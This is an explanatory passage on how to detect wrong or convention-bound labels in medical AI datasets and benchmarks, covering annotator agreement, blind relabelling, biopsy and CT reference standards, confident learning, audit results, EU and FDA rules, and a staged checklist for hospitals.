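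The best published model nevertheless matches 98.8% of the test labels. Even if all its disagreements fell on wrong labels, it would still reproduce almost nine in ten of them. Some of this agreement may come from memorisation, since 35% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set. The collection also contains placeholder pages for unavailable images, most of which are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels.

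### Agreement statistics and repeated cases

The cheapest check is to have two or more annotators label the same cases independently and calculate kappa. A low value can expose vague instructions, careless work or differences in personal habits, but kappa cannot detect an error the annotators share.

Dental X-rays are a good example because researchers have compared them with tissue. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews studies of inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In one of them, two specialists read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth (kappa 0.56). Better agreement would not have made the labels much more accurate. In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the disease visible under the microscope, compared with 89% on cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional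 scan.

Agreement between annotators is also a poor measure of lapses by any one of them. The person managing the work can measure these by putting old cases back into an annotator's queue a few weeks later, without marking them as repeats. The direction of the changes is as informative as their number. Suppose an annotator labels 100 cases early in a shift and sees them again late in another shift. If 12 labels change, 10 from positive to negative and 2 the other way, the annotator probably misses more findings when tired. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

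Giving an annotator the same case twice won't reveal consistent habits, such as always calling borderline films normal. To find those, auditors can also add cases whose answer is known from another source, such as X-rays of patients whose pneumonia was confirmed by a CT scan. These cases can also reveal errors that annotators share, provided that the annotators don't recognise them as tests.

### Relabelling and adjudication

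Outside experts can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. In *The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP*, which presents a set of tasks for programs that read medical reports, two readers who had not labelled that task before annotated each of 550 reports, giving every report three independent annotations. But the new readers had not received the original annotators' training and could not consult clinicians, so some of the disagreements may have been their mistakes.

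A sample of 400 cases is enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. Unlike the sample in Rafferty and Rajan's audit, it should include plenty of cases labelled negative, so that auditors can find omissions.

When outside annotators disagree with the original labels, the disagreement alone does not show who is right. Auditors can learn more by having the outsiders label the sample twice, first by their own practice and later by the original written instructions. If most disagreements disappear the second time, the two groups were following different conventions. If they remain, the instructions may be unclear or the original annotators may not have followed them. Outsiders who trained in the same tradition as the original annotators may also overlook the same things.

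Checking only a sample of labels can also hide patterns in the errors. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from 16,000 training pages that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting pages that fitted several categories. Their full review put the figure at 9.0%, a larger difference than chance would explain. They suggest that some errors become apparent only when a reviewer sees a whole category. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and only a reviewer who had read many pages in both categories would notice that they were more common under "presentation".

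An adjudicated test set can recover findings that most annotators missed, as it did for Krause and colleagues' retinal photographs. It works less well if the adjudicator sees the answers the study will later score, as the senior expert did in *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*. The researchers accept that this may have favoured the anaesthesiologists over the AI systems and that they cannot tell from the comparison which is better.

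Another shortcut is to call in a second expert only when the software and a single grader disagree. Nobody re-examines the cases on which the two agree, as in the Chinese screening study by Wang, Han and colleagues, so this can raise the software's measured accuracy but never lower it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found this shortcut in some single-grader studies of software for eye images. Of the 167 test datasets it examined, one person had labelled 17%, two people 26% and three or more 25%, and the number was not reported for the rest.

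### Several sites' labels and breakdowns by group

Annotators from several sites can label the same images, and the model can then be scored against each site's labels to test whether it has learned one site's convention. Because the images are the same, neither the scanner nor the mix of patients can explain a difference in the model's scores. Swapping training and test sites, as Ianatchkova did, usually changes images and labels together, so the Shapley method has to estimate the effect of changing only one.

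When two sites label the same images, only the images they label differently can show whether a model follows one site's labelling more than the other's. Suppose hospitals A and B give different yes-or-no labels to 30 of 300 X-rays, and a model trained at A matches A's label on 24 of them. If the model were equally likely to match either hospital, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. This comparison misses conventions that both hospitals follow. It can also mislead if B's radiologists are unused to A's scanner, because they may misread images that they would label correctly in the format they are used to.

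Comparing annotators' rates of positive labels takes little work if the dataset records who labelled each case. When a labelling firm distributes cases at random, the rates should be about the same. If the average is 20% and each person labels 500 cases, chance will usually keep individuals between about 16.5% and 23.5%, so someone at 12% is applying a stricter rule or missing findings. But many hospitals send difficult cases to senior staff, so differences between annotators there may come from their patients.

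Checks for unfair treatment commonly compare a model's results across patient groups, but these comparisons often rely on the labels that may be wrong. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes one standard measure, the equality of opportunity difference, which is the gap in sensitivity between two groups. Suppose annotators miss a disease in 30% of the women who have it and 10% of the men who have it. A model that copies the labels perfectly has a sensitivity of 100% for both groups when measured against those labels, so the gap is zero, although its true sensitivity is 70% for women and 90% for men.

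The other measure, the statistical parity difference, compares the share of each group that the model flags. Here the model flags 14% of women and 18% of men, a difference that would alert a researcher to a possible problem. But the same figures could arise if the disease were really less common in women, and checking that would require a source other than these labels. Dombrowski and colleagues add that many medical image collections lack the social and demographic information needed for such comparisons.

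### Comparison with biopsy, scans or follow-up

The most informative check compares the model with evidence that neither the model nor the annotators used. Alkhattab and Bokhary give a formula for what a sensitivity measured against readers of the same image would imply about the disease:

sensitivity to disease = Sₘ × Sᵣ + (1 − Cₘ) × (1 − Sᵣ)

Here Sₘ and Cₘ are the model's sensitivity and specificity measured against the readers' labels, and Sᵣ is the readers' sensitivity to the disease. The first term covers diseased teeth that the readers found and the model flagged. The second covers diseased teeth that the readers missed but the model flagged, at its usual false-alarm rate. If a model has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and its readers find 27% of the diseased teeth, the model's sensitivity to disease is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or 26%.

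The formula assumes that the model depends on the disease only through the readers' labels. A model that picks up signs the readers ignored would do better than 26%, and one that is especially likely to miss the lesions the readers missed would do worse. Alkhattab and Bokhary stress that a study with only the readers' labels cannot show which of these is true, so nobody can use the formula to correct a published score.

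Researchers tested one commercial dental system against two kinds of reference, human readings of X-rays and cone-beam CT. Its sensitivity was 92.3% against two people reading the same 20 X-rays. In a separate study of 339 teeth, its sensitivity against cone-beam CT was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The studies had different patients and designs, so the reference standard may not account for the whole gap, but only the 47.9% figure measures how much disease the system finds.

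A hospital that cannot scan or biopsy everyone, as is often the case, can verify a sample instead, if it chooses the patients by a known rule and corrects for that rule. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The hospital scans all 100 and finds disease in 80, then scans a random 180 of the other 900 and finds disease in 9. Adding the results without correction gives a sensitivity of 80 out of 89, or 90%. But the 180 patients are a fifth of the unflagged patients, so the 9 cases represent about 45, and the sensitivity is about 80 out of 125, or 64%.

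Independent evidence is also imperfect. Cone-beam CT misses some disease, doctors usually biopsy only what looks suspicious, and patients' outcomes depend on treatment.

### Confident learning

The checks so far need more human judgement or new medical evidence. Confident learning, an algorithm for finding wrong labels, needs only the dataset itself. It works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and record its probabilities for the fifth, then rotate until every case has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
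2. For each category, average the model's probability for that category over all the cases that carry its label. This average becomes the category's threshold.
3. Count the cases that have one label but exceed the threshold for another. From these counts, estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
4. Flag about that many labels for a person to check.

If X-rays labelled "pneumonia" get an average pneumonia probability of 0.70, an image labelled "normal" that gets 0.78 counts as a likely missed pneumonia. Each category has its own threshold so that the algorithm doesn't flag a whole category just because the model is generally less sure about it. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two ways of choosing the labels in step 4. Within each category, one takes the cases whose assigned label the model gives the lowest probability, and the other takes those that most resemble a particular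 other category.

The algorithm is good at finding isolated mistakes. Suppose 100 bedside films show clearly enlarged hearts and annotators labelled 95 of them correctly. The model will give each film a probability of about 0.95 of showing an enlarged heart, and the five wrong labels will conflict with its predictions. But suppose the hospital's convention is not to mention enlarged hearts on bedside films, and 90 of the 100 are labelled "normal". The model will then learn a probability of about 0.10, and the ten correct labels will conflict with its predictions instead.

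Larson and Leach compared the labels flagged by confident learning with their own review, which had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Depending on which of 11 kinds of model supplied the predictions, confident learning estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. It flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that the review had questioned, with the lowest share coming from the most accurate model.

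The errors in this collection mostly follow a pattern that a model can learn. Of the pages wrongly labelled "letter" for which the reviewers could find a correct category, 84% were memos. Almost a third of the "letter" labels in the test set were wrong or doubtful, and the algorithm found 12% of these wrong or doubtful labels. Because 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong or doubtful, it was still an efficient way to find some errors, though a poor way to estimate how many there were.

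Other algorithms have the same weakness if they judge labels with a model trained on those labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many combinations of techniques and found none that was best in every setting. The most consistent one averaged a model's probabilities over all of training. Averaging helps because models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, but it is less likely to reveal a labelling convention, which is itself a general pattern.

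### Benchmark audits since 2021

Curtis Northcutt and colleagues made confident learning widely known with a 2021 audit of ten popular benchmarks. According to *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), the error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). These rates reveal little about labelling conventions that run through a whole dataset.

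Newer audits often use the answers of many existing models instead of training one on the suspect labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applied a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. If able models keep failing a question that should be easy for them, the answer key may be wrong. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

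Checking unflagged items was valuable because a low error rate in a large group can still mean many errors. If the method flagged 500 of 10,000 items, these rates would imply 405 faulty items among the flagged and 285 among the rest. Land traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions and mistakes that benchmarks had copied from older datasets. Some reward models agreed with the wrong labels suspiciously often, which may mean they had learned the benchmark's errors.

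AI systems can also inspect labels directly, but how well they do depends on the data. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges together found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found in part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, but almost none of the ones the annotator had found in another collection, ImageNet-A. There was only one annotator, so the human labels are not a firm standard either.

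*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) relies more on people to correct a test set. The task is to decide which meaning of a word applies, such as whether a "bank" is a lender or the side of a river. Models flagged suspect labels, and independent experts decided each case under a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. The paper suggests also giving the experts a random sample of unflagged labels, to estimate how many errors remain, and hiding which labels were flagged, so that the flags do not influence the experts.

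Correcting labels can also improve the models trained on them, but testing this requires data from an independent source. The word-sense researchers trained systems on new labels, 21% of which differed from the originals. These systems scored higher on older, human-labelled test sets that the researchers had no part in making, so the improvement cannot come from matching the researchers' own convention. Larson and Leach found that training on corrected labels raised every model's average accuracy per category by 1.6 to 9.6 points on 1,002 documents from other sources. However, the same research group had assembled those documents, so some of this gain may reflect shared definitions of the categories.

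### How often medical studies report these checks

Most published studies give readers little information for judging the labels. Of the 44 dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary identified, 17 gave an agreement statistic for their own labels and 5 tested the model on data from outside the institution that developed it. In 33 studies, the reference standard was only someone's reading of the same image that was given to the model. These 44 studies are not a representative sample, but reviews of other fields give similar results.

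Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, examined 28 collections of images from cervical smear tests. They counted four with a formal measure of agreement, but only two of these came with figures for how often the annotators agreed. Of the other two, one kept only images on which all annotators agreed, and one gave a rule for merging the boxes that annotators drew around cells. Three collections had labels confirmed by tissue samples.

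External validation is rare as well. Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care*, found it in 21 of 226 studies of programs that read cancer patients' notes. In a narrower review of urological cancers, Greß, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, found it in 2 of 14. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reported it in 20 of 264. Among the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, four had external validation and none reported how well the human raters agreed.

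Breast imaging studies do better. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, 8 of 13 studies included external validation and all 13 used biopsy as the reference standard. Cancer screening routinely produces biopsies. Also, studies that compare software with radiologists usually test it at a later stage of development than studies that introduce a new model.

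### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data rules for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices. Developers must document how they collected and labelled their data and look for biases that could harm people. The data must be representative, suited to the place and setting in which the system will be used and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not define a labelling error, but it requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer could use that statement to explain whether a label records a disease or a radiologist's opinion.

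These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The agency recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the labels, the agency also asks for the grading protocol and an assessment of how much the clinicians' answers varied.

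Researchers also follow checklists when they publish, mainly CLAIM for medical imaging, STARD-AI for diagnostic tests and TRIPOD+AI for prediction models. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that all three cover how researchers obtained the reference standard and why they chose it, how many annotators there were, what qualifications they had and how much their labels varied. None covers whether the annotators relied on the same image as the model. Researchers can therefore complete every item even if their study measures only agreement with a human reader. Alkhattab and Bokhary propose adding one question about this to CLAIM.

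General checklists also leave out details that matter in a particular specialty. Sultana and colleagues propose 16 extra items for cervical smears, including some on staining, scanning and annotation.

### An order of checks for a hospital

A hospital that receives a model can start with checks that need no labels and move on to more expensive ones:

| Check | Data needed | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
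| 1. Read the labelling documents | The developer's definitions, instructions and reference standard | A label means something different locally |
| 2. Run the model without showing staff the results | About 1,000 recent images, with scanner, ward and patient group | The share of flagged patients jumps between scanners or wards |
| 3. Compare the outputs with existing reports | The reports on those images | Most disagreements go in one direction |
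| 4. Have local experts relabel images blind | 300 to 400 random images and at least two experts | The model matches the developer's rules but not local practice |
| 5. Compare with independent evidence | CT, biopsy or follow-up for flagged patients and a random sample of the others | The model and the radiologists miss the same disease |

The first check, asking the developer who assigned the labels and by what rules, can make some of the others unnecessary. If the developer counted every lung opacity as pneumonia and the hospital does not, the model will appear to raise false alarms, and the hospital will know why before it runs any images. If the developer cannot say how the labels were assigned, the hospital has to rely more on the later checks.

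A difference between scanners in the second check is a reason to look more closely at the images, although sicker patients on one ward could also explain it. The third check is quick but uses routine reports, which often leave out findings. The hospital should examine any disagreements and should not retrain the model on the reports yet.

In the fourth check, the experts label the images once by local practice and once by the developer's rules. If the model does well only under the developer's rules, it works as designed, and the hospital must decide which convention serves its patients better. If it does badly under both, a difference in the scanner or the patients is a more likely cause. For a rare condition, 400 random images may include only a few positive cases, so the experts should also label extra flagged images, and the analysis must account for how those were chosen.

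Only the fifth check can find disease that everyone misses, but a hospital cannot give healthy patients CT scans just to test software. It can instead use scans that doctors ordered for other reasons, though those patients are probably sicker than average, or it can follow a random sample of unflagged patients through their records.

Conditions change after a model is installed, so the hospital should keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 images with adjudicated labels. After a software update, it can rerun the model on this set, and any change in the outputs must come from the software. After a change in clinical guidelines, it can add the same images to the radiologists' queue to see whether they now label them differently. The fixed set cannot show the effects of a new scanner, so after installing one, the hospital has to repeat the second and fourth checks on new images.
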